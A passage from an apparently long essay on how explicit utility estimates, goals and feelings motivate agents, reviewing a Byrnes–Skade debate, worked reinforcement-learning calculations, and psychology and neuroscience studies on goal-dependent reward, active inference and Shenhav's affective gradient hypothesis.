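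As evidence, Byrnes described what happens when approval is missing. Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, take highly paid jobs so that they can give money away, a practice called earning to give. Byrnes said that an ordinary person who hears about this will assume that it's a lie or that something is wrong with whoever does it. He said it doesn't occur to them that someone might take a socially odd first step because of its expected results. He added that in most fiction only villains are allowed to make elaborate plans, while heroes do what everyone would immediately applaud.

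These examples show what people expect of each other, but they are weaker evidence about what motivates the unusual people Skade had in mind, since a listener may be wrong to think the donor is lying. Earning to give is also not a clear case of acting without approval, because some donors have friends who admire it. Byrnes could fairly say that those friends supply the reward. He would still have to explain why they admire such an odd career, and part of the answer is presumably that somebody calculated how much good it does.

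Skade agreed that Byrnes was probably right about how people, including Skade himself, find the motivation for long-term objectives, or at least that the motivation probably doesn't come from the value function deferring to the world model's estimates. He said that nearly all his thoughts had enough valence for more immediate reasons, such as his self-image. But he thought this didn't undermine his main claim, and argued that the estimates still determine which plan he chooses.

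### A thousand lives

Skade thought explicit estimates were necessary partly because feelings don't grow in proportion to what they are about. He said the valence of saving 1,000 lives is not a thousand times the valence of saving one. Suppose it is three times the valence. One plan saves one life for certain, and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The risky plan saves 10 lives on average, compared with 1 for the safe plan. But if a person weights the feelings by the probabilities, the safe plan scores 1 and the risky plan scores 0.01 × 3 = 0.03.

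Researchers call this insensitivity to amounts scope neglect. In the best-known study, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the measure would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

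The economist Michael Hanemann criticised the study in *Valuing the Environment Through Contingent Valuation* (1994). The questionnaire also described the deaths as shares of the bird population: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". A respondent who went by the percentages had some reason to treat the three cases as similar. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), Richard Carson listed more than thirty studies whose results conflict with the idea that people ignore amounts.

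The critics give good reason to doubt that people ignore amounts altogether. Skade needs only the weaker claim that feelings grow much more slowly than amounts, and people can offer more for a larger benefit without offering proportionally more. However, willingness to pay is a poor measure of valence, because people have limited incomes and may reasonably care less about the last thousand birds than about the first.

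The bird study also creates a difficulty for Skade. Respondents were given the number of birds and had to answer with a number of their own, so they could easily have corrected their feelings by calculation. Instead, their answers seem to have followed their feelings about an oil-covered bird. Skade restricted his claim to very intelligent and reflective people, so the study doesn't refute him, but it suggests that deferring to calculation is uncommon.

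Byrnes did not discuss the thousand lives directly, but he explained why reflective people might have more consistent desires. Hard thinking tends to bring up thoughts about oneself, and people also use it to reconcile conflicting desires. The desires that seem good to a person when she thinks about herself will therefore fit together better than her other desires. A thought such as "I'm someone who takes numbers seriously" could make her choose the risky plan.

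### Learning to follow the number

Skade sketched how an agent might come to rely on its explicit utility estimates. At some point the agent asks what its goals are. After answering, it makes plans that its value function rates more highly, so asking about goals gains valence. Next, it starts checking whether each plan would achieve the stated goal. The checks expose inconsistencies that the value function had missed, so checking gains valence too. Eventually the explicit predictions prove more accurate than the value function's, and each correction moves the value function closer to copying them.

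Skade thought the value function might learn to rely on explicit utility estimates in long projects, because this would let the agent finish difficult tasks that bring reward. Byrnes objected that something like temporal-difference learning is a simple equation and cannot change a weight today because of a benefit years away.

A small calculation, which neither of them gave, shows what such a rule could learn. Let x be the world model's utility estimate for a plan, and let the value function's guess be w × x, where w is a learned weight. When the plan is over, a reward r arrives and the rule corrects w:

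w ← w + α(r − wx)x

The term in brackets is again the prediction error. The rule multiplies it by x because changing w changes the guess by x times as much. Suppose w starts at 0, α = 0.1, and plans with estimates of 1, 2 and 3 bring rewards of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

| Estimate x | Guess wx | Reward r | New w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 0.473 |

If the agent keeps having experiences like these, w settles at 0.5 and every guess is correct. If the world model then generates a new kind of plan and estimates its utility at 1,000, the value function scores the plan at 500, although the agent has never received a reward above 1.5. An attractive ordinary plan, such as getting the candy, scored 2.5.

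The deference has grounding in origin, because only rewards raised w above 0. If the same three estimates had preceded rewards of 1, −2 (a punishment) and 1, the best-fitting w would be 0, since the good and bad surprises cancel out. The agent would then be as indifferent to the estimate of 1,000 as Byrnes is to the number of odd-buttoned shirts.

The calculation also supports Byrnes's objection about foresight. The agent learned from completed plans to defer to its estimates. It could also learn this from week-long projects, but not yet from a plan for the next fifty years. If it defers to its estimates over that period, it is extrapolating from shorter plans.

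How far it can extrapolate depends on the assumed shape of the value function. A function that rises to 1.5 and then stays flat fits the three rewards as well as a straight line does, but it gives the new plan a score of 1.5, the same as a plan with an estimate of 3. The agent would then be insensitive to the size of its own utility estimates, which were supposed to correct its scope neglect. A signal in the brain presumably has some maximum strength, so a score of 500 is unrealistic. Skade could accept a curve that flattens gradually, provided that a larger estimate always gets a somewhat larger score. Such a curve would rank the plans correctly, but it would not make a plan with a thousand times the utility a thousand times as attractive.

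### The keeper

After conceding the point about social motives, Skade asked Byrnes to distinguish his motivation to work on alignment from his choice of a particular problem within it. Perhaps he was motivated to think about such problems because his role models would approve, but he had chosen the problem by asking which plan would most reduce the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Skade held that this choice didn't depend on the value function, and that such choices together achieve very distant goals.

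As an extreme case, Skade imagined a keeper, someone trained to reason exceptionally well in dath ilan, a fictional civilisation invented by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. This keeper has learned good methods for estimating the expected utility of each action, and even of each possible next thought, and he uses them constantly. Skade found it odd to describe the keeper as an ordinary reinforcement learner, and thought it plausible that a very capable AI would have to think somewhat like him.

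Byrnes saw no difficulty. If the keeper uses a method, he must find it motivating, and he finds it motivating because of his past rewards. When he chooses between plans, his world model predicts that plan A reduces the risk more than plan B, and his value function assigns a higher value to lower risk. The world model and the value function have the same roles in the plan to pick the lock.

Both men could accept the following example, which again uses invented numbers. Suppose the concept "the plan that my calculation favours" has a weight of +3 for the keeper. His three plans have estimates of 4, 7 and 9, so the +3 goes to the third. Then he finds a mistake, and the first plan's estimate rises to 11. The +3 now goes to the first plan, and he carries out that one instead. His value function has not changed. It motivated him to act on the calculation, which determined the plan he chose. This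 version also avoids the problem of extrapolation, because the value function responds only to which plan has the highest estimate, not to the size of that estimate.

Any belief can change a choice in this way, as finding the key did for the man who wanted candy. Having the standard of success in his world model as well would make the keeper special. Skade suggested that the keeper is attracted by a thought like "I am thinking like the person I want to be". If so, a calculation that aimed at something else might attract him just as much.

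Skade therefore asked how the value function could learn that a high probability of catastrophe is bad. Byrnes suggested that the person may have copied the attitude from people he admires, or that he imagines the catastrophe as physically painful, or as the end of friendship and of satisfying his curiosity. These are plausible reasons for him to find catastrophe repellent, but they seem too coarse to separate a plan that lowers the risk by 0.3% from one that lowers it by 0.2%, because he would feel nearly the same about both. Skade seems to be right that the person uses the estimates to choose between such plans, and Byrnes can still be right about why he cares which one is chosen.

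One could tell the two possibilities apart by changing what the calculation counts. Suppose an argument convinces the keeper that he should include the welfare of insects, which he has never cared about, and this reverses his ranking. He should lose interest in the new total if he valued the calculation only as a way of protecting people, but act on it if he values following his calculations as such. The two men's predictions would differ only if real or imagined approval for following arguments did not influence the keeper.

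### Jazz during depression

Skade supposed that the keeper's training rewarded him for thinking productively. His value function would then keep giving valence to productive thinking, whatever goal he later applied it to. Byrnes answered that Skade was imagining a system that learns first and acts afterwards. Engineers often build AI systems this way, with no further learning after training. In Byrnes's view, a brain never stops learning, so the absence of an expected reward would soon correct the keeper's value function.

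He gave the example of a woman who has always liked jazz and is now clinically depressed. She puts on a record and finds that she doesn't enjoy it. She turns it off and learns that it isn't worth turning on, at least in this mood.

The weight on utility estimates would fall in the same way. If w is 0.5 and a plan with an estimate of 1 brings no reward, one correction with α = 0.1 gives

0.5 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.45

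After ten such disappointments, w is about 0.17. As long as learning continues, the deference depends on primary rewards to maintain it as well as to create it. Byrnes allowed that the imagined approval of an admired teacher might sustain the keeper's belief in his methods long after he graduated. Skade agreed that his own suggestion was unrealistic, for the reason Byrnes had given. Finding out how quickly learned values fade requires extinction experiments, in which a reward stops coming and researchers observe the behavior it had supported.

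Jazz is an easy case for Byrnes, because the record disappoints her within minutes. A project that should pay off in thirty years can go on for a long time without contradicting any prediction. Suppose that its utility estimate stays at 1,000 and its score at 500. On a day when nothing happens, temporal-difference learning with a discount factor of 1 compares yesterday's score with today's reward plus today's score:

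0 + 500 − 500 = 0

Because the estimate determines both scores, there is no error and the weight doesn't change, even if the estimate is badly wrong. The keeper also uses estimates for small plans that end soon, and disappointments with those might still lower the weight. But a person can learn that her estimates are reliable about weekends and mistakenly conclude that they are reliable about decades. The jazz lover's lesson was limited to her mood, and lessons from short plans may be just as limited.

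### Results that reward never tested

Elsewhere, in a discussion of AI that keeps learning while it acts, Byrnes accepted that continual correction can't help with actions the agent cannot undo or situations it deliberately avoids. For example, he says he doesn't want to take highly addictive drugs. As long as he acts on that judgement, he will never get the reward that would change his mind. That is fortunate in his case, but someone with a mistaken estimate could also avoid everything that might correct it.

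In reply to Byrnes, Skade pointed out that many utility functions fit the same rewards in familiar situations but disagree with one another in new ones. He thinks that people share some machinery that makes their values carry over to new situations in similar ways, and that a mind with another design would probably carry them over differently. This is why he was dissatisfied with Byrnes's definition of inner alignment. He admitted that one could still call a value function misaligned if it defers to a calculation with the wrong goal, but he thought it strange to blame the value function when it had contributed so little to the result.

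The deference calculation can illustrate his worry. Suppose a woman's friends have always heard about the people she helped and praised her for it. On three occasions she helped 1, 2 and 3 people and received rewards of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Her world model could define utility as the number of people she helps, or as the number of people her friends know she has helped. The two estimates have been equal every time, so a weight of 0.5 on either one fits her rewards. Then she thinks of a way to help 1,000 people in secret. The plan scores 500 under the first definition and 0 under the second.

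Her past rewards explain why she acts on such estimates, but not which definition she uses, because they fit both definitions equally well. Which one she uses depends on how she has come to think about helping people, and an argument might change it. Byrnes would expect her to imagine her friends' admiration when she considers the secret plan, which could make the plan attractive even on the second definition. If no approval follows, real or imagined, she will learn to give her estimates less weight, but only after she has carried out the plan.

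## The view that goals supply their own value

Some psychologists and neuroscientists hold that adopting a goal makes progress towards it rewarding, even if the goal is arbitrary. People enjoy solving crosswords, for example, although the answers are no use to them. On this view, the decision to solve the crossword makes each answer rewarding, and these rewards train the value function much as food would. Byrnes would instead look for an older reward behind the enjoyment, such as pride in being clever. The woman who could help 1,000 people in secret had two definitions of utility, and both fitted her past rewards. Those who think goals supply their own value would say that whichever definition she adopts as her goal will determine what counts as success for her.

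In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* (2023), Molinaro and Collins defined a goal as an abstract representation of a future state that someone is trying to bring about. They took the definition from Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, and from Randall O'Reilly. They argued that people can treat almost any neutral state as a reward, and so "hack" an innate reward system for their own purposes.

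A goal in this sense marks one outcome as the thing to aim for, whether or not the person believes it is best, so it differs from an explicit utility estimate. The woman on the sofa believes going to the gym would be best, but she may not have made it her goal. The view implies that if she did, each step towards the gym would become rewarding. It doesn't yet explain how she gets from the belief to the goal.

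### Before and after choosing a goal

In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), O'Reilly and his colleagues proposed that the brain first selects a goal and then pursues it, using a substantially different value function in each phase. Someone choosing a holiday might weigh the drawbacks of a mountain hike against the pleasure of a beach. Once she has set off up the mountain, she might judge each path by whether it leads to the top.

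They also argued that starting from a goal reduces computation. If ten actions are possible at each of six steps, an agent that searches forward faces a million sequences, but one that already has a goal can reason backwards from it and consider only the actions that lead there.

O'Reilly, Russin and Herd later assigned the parts of such a decision to different areas of the frontal lobes. In the models they describe, dorsal and lateral areas represent possible plans, ventral and medial areas represent outcomes that matter emotionally, and the anterior cingulate cortex represents a plan's overall utility compared with other plans. That overall utility depends on outcomes that already matter to the person. Although it sounds much like an explicit utility estimate, nothing in this division of functions implies that she could change it by argument.

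O'Reilly's framework, now called Rubicon, does not make goals independent of primary reward either. *Emotion*, an online account of it, lists bodily and social needs and gives each a drive level, which rises as the need goes unmet. Goals guide behavior towards meeting these needs. In this framework, a goal can change what a person finds valuable while she pursues it, but her needs still influence which goals she takes up. A stronger claim is that a goal can be rewarding even if it meets no need. Psychologists have tested something close to this by giving people meaningless goals.

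### Learning from an image that means success

McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, told participants which of two unfamiliar images counted as success. Participants then had to learn by trial and error which actions produced that image. The researchers compared this with learning from numeric points, which are secondary rewards that people have learned to value through their association with other rewards.

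Participants learned from the images, though less well than from points. Brain scans showed reward-like signals in dopaminergic circuits, which respond to prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual reward. The later reward signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex was more active as a participant took in the goal. But in the dorsomedial striatum, the prediction errors for goal images were not statistically significant.

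Molinaro and Collins repeated the comparison online. In each block, participants saw six pictures, such as vegetables, and had to learn which of three keys was correct for each. In some blocks, a correct key brought "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In the others, each trial began with two abstract fractals labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal". Participants then saw the goal fractal if they pressed a correct key and the nongoal fractal if they pressed a wrong one, this time without labels. The first experiment used new fractals on every trial, and the second used the same pair throughout.

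In *When 0 is good*, Pan, Molinaro and Collins made the goal misleading by telling participants in some blocks to aim for "+0" instead of "+1". Guessing would give 33% accuracy in all three experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Accuracy with +1 as success | Accuracy with the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molinaro and Collins, new fractals each trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| Molinaro and Collins, same fractals throughout | 93 | 79% | 76% |
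| Pan and colleagues, +0 as the goal | 90 | 83% | 77% |

The three-point gap in the second row is small but reliable, at about 0.4 standard deviations of the differences between each participant's two scores (t = 3.78). Participants had no preference between the two fractals before the task, but afterwards they rated the goal fractal 0.65 higher on a five-point scale. They rated getting it as slightly less rewarding than getting a point (3.41 against 3.60).

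The first row matters most for the view because a label gave each fractal its role in one trial, before the participant had received anything good along with it. The light in the earlier example gained value only after the agent had found food twice.

Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, propose that goal-dependent outcomes are a third class of reward, beside primary and secondary ones. They argue against the explanation that people did better when the fractals stayed the same because repetition slowly gave the goal fractal value through association, as it did for the light. At first, people hold the goal in working memory, the small store for information in current use, and compare each outcome with it, which leaves less room for learning the task. If the goals share a simple feature, people can replace the images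 with a rule, such as "all goal images are purple", and eventually apply it without effort.

In one experiment, 54 participants learned less well from a single pair of images than from points (d = 0.41, in standard deviations). Their accuracy fell further as the number of pairs in a block rose from one to four, even though each trial displayed the only pair relevant to it. In another, 51 participants saw geometric figures that differed in shape, colour and fill. They learned better when one feature identified the goals, such as when every goal was a filled figure, than when they needed all three features (d = 0.54). Both conditions used the same number of images and repeated them equally often. In a further experiment, repeating goal images more often did not improve learning when there were too many images to hold in working memory.

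These results are hard to explain if each image gradually gains its own value. But the general idea of "reaching the goal" may have gained its value long ago, and participants may simply have learned which images counted.

The images also may not have worked as rewards at all. A person can learn from an image that she pressed the right key without finding the image rewarding. When Pan and colleagues compared mathematical models of their participants' choices, the best model combined working memory with a habit-like process that strengthens whatever key a person presses for a picture, correct or not. It did better than models in which outcomes slowly train a value function, because participants repeated their own mistakes more than those models predict. This model also fitted best when "+1" was the goal, so learning from ordinary points may not have relied on a value function either.

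If people mostly remembered the right answers, their accuracy shows that a goal can direct learning, but not that it creates reward. The brain scans by McDougle and colleagues are better evidence that goals create reward, because they showed reward-like signals.

### Choosing the worst item

If adopting a goal changes what is valuable, people who aim to pick something bad should treat badness as valuable. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) tested this with consumer goods in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*. Participants first rated how much they would like to have each product. They then saw four products at a time and chose the best one in some blocks and the worst in others. There were two studies with thirty participants each, and the second used functional magnetic resonance imaging to scan participants' brains.

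Earlier studies had found that people choose faster when all the options are good, and researchers had attributed this to reward. But in those studies, better products also fitted the goal better. Asking people to choose the worst product separates these two explanations. If reward speeds up choices, people should still choose faster when all four products are attractive, but if fit with the goal speeds up choices, they should choose more slowly.

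As the products' average value rose, people took less time to choose the best one and more time to choose the worst. In the first study, the slope of the logarithm of response time against average value was −0.33 when people chose the best and +0.42 when they chose the worst. In the second, the slopes were −0.39 and +0.38. Once the analysis accounted for how well the products fitted the goal, their reward value had no reliable effect on speed.

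The researchers focused on the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which usually become more active when people evaluate rewards. They tested whether activity there followed the products' average value or the advantage of the chosen product over the others. They calculated both measures twice, once from how much the person wanted the products and once from how well the products fitted the instruction.

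| What activity might follow | Estimated effect | p |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward value of the four products | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| Reward advantage of the chosen product | −0.03 | 0.657 |
| Average fit with the goal | 0.16 | 0.015 |
| Advantage of the chosen product in fitting the goal | 0.22 | 0.001 |

In this part of the brain, the comparison between products that a choice requires depended on the goal, and one instruction reversed which option counted as better. The same areas also registered how desirable the products were overall, whichever instruction applied. Participants likewise liked sets of attractive products more, and the instruction made no reliable difference to that.

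The brain effects were small. All the value measures together raised the share of explained variation in activity from 6.2% to 6.9%, though activity on single trials is always noisy. Frömer and colleagues also point out that when one product clearly fits the instruction, the choice is easy and the person feels confident, which is pleasant. They suggest that the signal that followed the goal might reflect this feeling rather than the value of the goal itself.

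Participants also didn't have to give up anything good to follow the instruction. The choices were hypothetical, except in a follow-up where they received one of the products. Response times there also followed the goal, but correctly marking a product as the worst may have helped people get one they wanted. The experiment is good evidence that a goal can change how the brain compares options, but it can't show how strongly a goal would motivate someone who had to give something up to pursue it.

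### Pseudo-rewards

In reinforcement learning, a planner can use a goal in the world model to train the value function by adding its own rewards, called pseudo-rewards, to those the agent receives from outside. Pseudo-rewards would help the researcher in Skade's example, who gets no reward for cleaning her data until the experiment succeeds.

Krueger and Griffiths (2018), in *Shaping Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning with Model-Based Pseudorewards*, combine a planner with a simple learner that has no model of its own. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward R, the learner trains on

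R′ = R + F, where F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is a number the planner assigns to each state. For Φ, Krueger and Griffiths use the planner's estimate of the state's value under the best possible policy, or rule for choosing actions. The pseudo-reward F then compares the value of the agent's new state with that of its previous state.

Suppose places A, B and C lie in a line, with A next to food and C furthest away. Food gives a reward of 1 and ends the trial, and γ is 0.9. The planner works out that A is worth 1, B is worth 0.9 and C is worth 0.81. If the agent moves from B to A, the pseudo-reward is

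0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0

If it moves from B to C instead, the pseudo-reward is

0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171

The learner finds out at once that turning back was a mistake, even though it has never reached the food. In a simulated maze with a shortest path of 24 steps, it could find that path on its first attempt if the planner had first worked back through all 24 steps. The method also took less computing time than Dyna, an older method in which the model replays past experiences to the learner.

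Krueger and Griffiths suggest that some emotions work as pseudo-rewards. For example, a dieter plans to choose salad at a buffet but takes a piece of pie and enjoys it. Her model of the world includes her goal of losing weight, so she can recognise the pie as a step away from that goal and feel guilty. The guilt makes her habit of taking pie weaker next time. Krueger and Griffiths tested the method only in simulations, so their account of human emotions remains a proposal.

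Pseudo-rewards of this form let a belief influence learning, but they cannot give the agent a new goal. When we add them up along a route, discounting later ones as usual, the values of the places in between cancel out. Every route from B to the food therefore receives the same total, −0.9, however many detours it includes. Adding the pseudo-rewards leaves the ranking of routes unchanged, so the policy that was best for the original reward is still best. If the original reward were 0 everywhere, the planner would assign every place a value of 0 and produce no pseudo-rewards.

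To make an arbitrary goal valuable, the planner would have to do something else, such as add a bonus of 2 for reaching a blue tile. An agent might then walk past the food to reach the tile. Krueger and Griffiths warn that additions outside their formula can lead a learner to a worse policy, and this policy is worse by the standard of the original reward. A defender of self-supplied value would accept that result, because pursuing a goal that has its own value sometimes means giving up other rewards, as when someone endures the pain of running a marathon.

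### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of behavior developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, has no separate reward signal. It represents an agent's preferences as a probability distribution over observations, p(o), which is high for observations the agent prefers, such as the taste of food. Formally, this distribution is a prior, which usually represents what someone believes before seeing the evidence.

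For each policy π, the agent predicts what it would observe. It then favours policies with a low expected free energy, G:

G(π) = −E[ln p(o)] − I(π)

E is the average over the observations the agent predicts under the policy. If the agent strongly prefers an observation, p(o) is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0, while the logarithm is a large negative number for an observation it hardly prefers. The first term therefore measures how far the expected results are from the preferred ones. The second term, I(π), is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about hidden facts.

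This looks unlike reinforcement learning, but any reward function can be rewritten as a set of preferences. Let r(o) be the reward for an observation, and set

ln p(o) = r(o) + c

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the formula gives

G(π) = −E[r(o)] − c − I(π)

The constant is the same for every policy, so it can't affect the choice. If the policies also offer equal information, the one with the lowest expected free energy has the highest expected reward.

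For example, an agent might be able to turn left to food, with a reward of 2, or right to an empty corridor, with a reward of 0. The corresponding preferences are about 0.88 for food and 0.12 for the empty corridor. Their logarithms are −0.13 and −2.13, which differ by 2, just as the rewards do. The agent turns left because that has the lower G, 0.13 compared with 2.13 for turning right.

Active inference is more than a change of notation because it values information for its own sake. Suppose two routes lead to the food, and one passes a sign showing which of two equally likely places will have food tomorrow. Reading the sign has an expected information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the agent will take that route even if its expected reward is up to 0.69 units lower. An ordinary reward-seeker would read the sign only if it expected the information to bring more reward later. An active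 inference agent that preferred all observations equally would still explore, so it could be motivated without preferring any outcome. But Friston's formula builds in that curiosity, much as the genome supplies innate drives in Byrnes's account.

In active inference, p(o) has the form of a belief, but it resembles a reward function more than the conclusion of an argument because the agent cannot revise it like an ordinary belief. Active inference therefore does not show that an ordinary belief can serve as a value function. A starving animal may correctly predict that it will find no food today, while p(o) remains high for food. If the animal revised p(o) to match what it usually observed, it would come to prefer hunger. The theory therefore needs separate distributions for what the agent predicts and what it prefers, and evidence about what happens must not simply overwrite the preferences.

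### Why participants accept the goal

Everyone in the experiments already had motives. The students received course credit, and Pan and colleagues paid their other participants $12 an hour. They had all agreed to follow instructions. Most people also like to feel competent, and Byrnes would add that many want approval, even from an experimenter they never meet. A fractal may therefore have had value only because it meant "I'm doing this correctly", an idea that years of reward had already made attractive. The instruction would then have connected something new to something the participant already wanted, just as finding the key to the candy cabinet does.

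A defender can answer that the money and credit compensated participants for their time but did not make one fractal worth more than another. Neither did any earlier experience with the fractals. Wanting to do well explains why participants accepted a goal, but only their belief about which image was the goal explains which image they then tried to produce. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that each valued outcome needs its own history of reward. Byrnes doesn't, because he allows a belief to direct an existing motive towards a new object.

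If an experimenter told participants that a picture of the odd-buttoned shirt from his example was their goal, they would presumably learn which keys produced it, as participants in the experiments did with filled figures. People are indifferent to "utility" as he defines it, but not to a goal they have accepted. Accepting the goal is the important step, and the experiments don't test it, because anyone who ignored the instructions was likely to fail the attention checks and be excluded from the analysis.

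Active inference has the same difficulty. Its formula works with any preferences, including a strong preference for one fractal, but it doesn't explain why a participant would adopt that preference when asked. Critics have also pointed out that an agent that only wanted to avoid surprise could stay in a dark, empty room. Friston and his colleagues reply that animals don't expect to live in dark rooms, because evolution has given them other expectations, such as being fed and warm. This answers the critics, but it makes the basic preferences innate, and therefore effectively primary rewards.

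Defenders of goals could also use the appeal to competence to support their own view. Suppose people are born with a drive that rewards them for reaching whatever goal they have adopted. Even if Byrnes counted this drive as a primary reward, it would make success at any goal rewarding, including the goal of carrying out the plan with the highest expected utility. The two sides would then disagree only about whether judging that something is worth doing can make it a person's goal, or whether she must first expect some other reward from it.

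In *Neural and Computational Mechanisms of Motivation and Decision-making*, Yee suggests that people and animals may act to reach a desired internal state, such as a good mood, being well fed or a tolerable level of effort, rather than simply to maximise external rewards. If so, people might adopt goals because of how they expect pursuing them to feel. For example, someone might start a crossword when bored on a train but not when in a hurry.

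Experimenters could test whether commitment alone makes a goal rewarding by asking people to choose a meaningless image in private and pursue it unobserved, with no payment for success. They would first measure how much each person cares about approval and about doing things well. If commitment is enough, people who are equally committed should respond equally to the image. If other motives supply the value, people with weaker motives should respond less, even when they remember the goal perfectly and sincerely intend to reach it. Molinaro and Collins name self-imposed goals as a subject for future research, since the goal in their experiments always came from someone else.

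## The view that only feeling moves us to act

Amitai Shenhav, a psychologist at Berkeley, proposes in *The affective gradient hypothesis* that people act only to feel better or to avoid feeling worse. For example, a participant who works to produce a meaningless fractal expects to feel pleased if she does the task well and uncomfortable if she does it badly, and Shenhav thinks these expected feelings are enough to explain her effort.

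If Shenhav is right, an explicit utility estimate motivates a person only if the estimate, or something it predicts, feels good or bad when the person acts. He doesn't claim that past reward must have produced that feeling. Byrnes thinks the estimate needs a history of reward, but his valence signal doesn't have to be felt. An estimate could therefore meet one requirement without meeting the other.

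### How expected feelings guide action

Most decisions don't involve strong emotion, so Shenhav defines affect broadly. It includes nearly neutral feelings, such as being fairly satisfied with one's lunch, and brief ones, such as the fear of having left one's coffee at home. A person can have several at once.

On his account, every situation someone can think of has some feeling attached to it, whether she is in it, remembers it or imagines it. A poster may remind her of a restaurant, or she may deliberately go through the places where she could have dinner. Either way, thinking of a meal brings up some of the feeling of eating it, so feelings can guide deliberate planning too. The feeling has more influence when the situation seems vivid, likely or near. Each action she could take makes some situations more likely and others less likely, and she tends to do whatever most improves how she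 expects to feel.

Shenhav's main example is someone writing a grant application. A rough calculation with invented numbers can illustrate the account. It multiplies how good each outcome would feel by its salience (how strongly it comes to mind, from 0 to 1) and by how much the action raises its probability.

| Action and outcome | Feeling | Salience | Rise in probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
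| Writing: submitting on time | 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Writing: winning the grant | 10 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Checking e-mail: relief at knowing what a message says | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Writing scores 1.35 in total and checking e-mail scores 0.9, so she writes. Then her phone buzzes, which raises the message's salience to 1 and the score for checking e-mail to 1.8. She stops writing, although her beliefs about the grant haven't changed. The application's only purpose is to win the grant, yet the prospect of winning contributes little to her motivation. Byrnes similarly thinks people pursue long projects mostly for rewards along the way.

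Beliefs affect the result because they supply the probabilities. But if none of a plan's outcomes has any feeling attached, every product is 0, however high the plan's expected utility. Shenhav allows that the brain may not add feelings up like this. He thinks each feeling may directly prompt the actions that would bring about its outcome, without the brain comparing a grant with an e-mail on a common scale.

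### The case against cold values

According to most theories of decision-making, the brain combines what it knows about each option into a single estimate of its value and picks the option with the highest estimate. Shenhav calls these estimates "cold" because they are supposed to work without feeling. Some theorists regard feelings as by-products of these values. Others regard feelings as experiences from which people learn values, as one input to a value, or as a separate impulsive system that competes with calm evaluation. Shenhav objects that all these theorists assume a kind of value that drives behavior independently of feeling, but leave unclear how it works. If this value doesn't come from feelings, they need to explain where it does come from and how the brain weighs it against feelings. If it does, they need to explain how the brain converts feelings about meals, films and partners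 into one quantity.

He also argues that the theories can't explain how people choose their goals. Models of self-control can explain how someone who already has a goal notices an error and concentrates harder. In a laboratory the experimenter provides that goal, but nobody tells the grant writer whether to go on writing, have a snack or go to the gym. Shenhav suggests that she doesn't need to rank her goals. She writes for as long as stopping would feel worse, and switches to something else when the feelings she expects from it become more prominent. On this view, her goal is an observer's summary of the feelings that are guiding her.

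The first argument shows that value theories have unsolved problems, but Shenhav's theory has similar ones. He lists as open questions how feelings become attached to outcomes, how the brain links them to actions, and whether people try to maximise pleasant feelings or to keep them at a certain level. He presents no new experiments, but cites studies in which feelings predicted people's choices better than the objective size of the rewards did. A theory in which feelings are one input to value would also predict that result.

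The broad definition of affect also makes the theory hard to refute. If someone calmly acts on a calculation, Shenhav can say that the person had a faint feeling about getting it right. He suggests measuring feelings separately, with self-reports, bodily responses and brain scans. These measures could provide evidence against his theory if people consistently chose the plan with the higher estimate even when they showed no measurable difference in feeling between the plans and no measurable response to the prospect of choosing wrongly.

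The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, places emotion after motivation. He defines motivation as the state in which an animal works to get a reward or avoid a punishment, and emotion as the state that follows when the reward or punishment does or doesn't arrive. He adds that an action involves very little emotion once it has become a habit. Shenhav excludes habits from his theory, so they are not a counterexample to it, but Rolls's definitions show that a theorist can give emotion a large role in learning without making it the only cause of action.

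Even if Shenhav is right, explicit estimates might still motivate people. He says that every situation a person can represent has some feeling attached, and that would include her own success in carrying out the best plan. His theory leaves open where feelings come from, so someone who believes that judgements can motivate could accept all of it and add that judging a plan to be best makes it feel attractive.

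### Valence as a representation of value

Carruthers gives evidence that beliefs can change how things feel. People enjoy a wine more if they expect it to taste good, and find a smell more unpleasant if they expect body odour. Jumping out of an aeroplane may be terrifying or exhilarating, depending on whether the jumper believes her parachute works. In the wine and smell examples, the belief strengthens or weakens a response to something the person is already tasting or smelling, so these examples don't show that a belief can produce a feeling by itself.

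Carruthers mainly discusses what valence, by which he means felt pleasantness or unpleasantness, conveys to the rest of the mind. The philosophers Barlassina and Hayward think it conveys a command. A pleasant experience contains the instruction "more of this!" and an unpleasant one "less of this!", where "this" means the experience itself. If they are right, and valence also motivates every decision, people act only to obtain or avoid their own experiences. Carruthers instead thinks that valence represents how good or bad a thing is, such as a cake or an approaching bear.

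Carruthers argues that valence tracks things that affected our ancestors' survival and reproduction, such as food, injury and other people's admiration, along with whatever predicts them. Choosing by valence is useful because valence carries this information. According to leading theories of how mental states get their content, this is enough to make valence a representation of value. Barlassina and Hayward would then have to show that it is also a command, and Carruthers sees no need for one. If an apple tastes better than expected, for example, the brain raises the value it has stored for apples, and explaining this doesn't require an instruction to have more of the experience.

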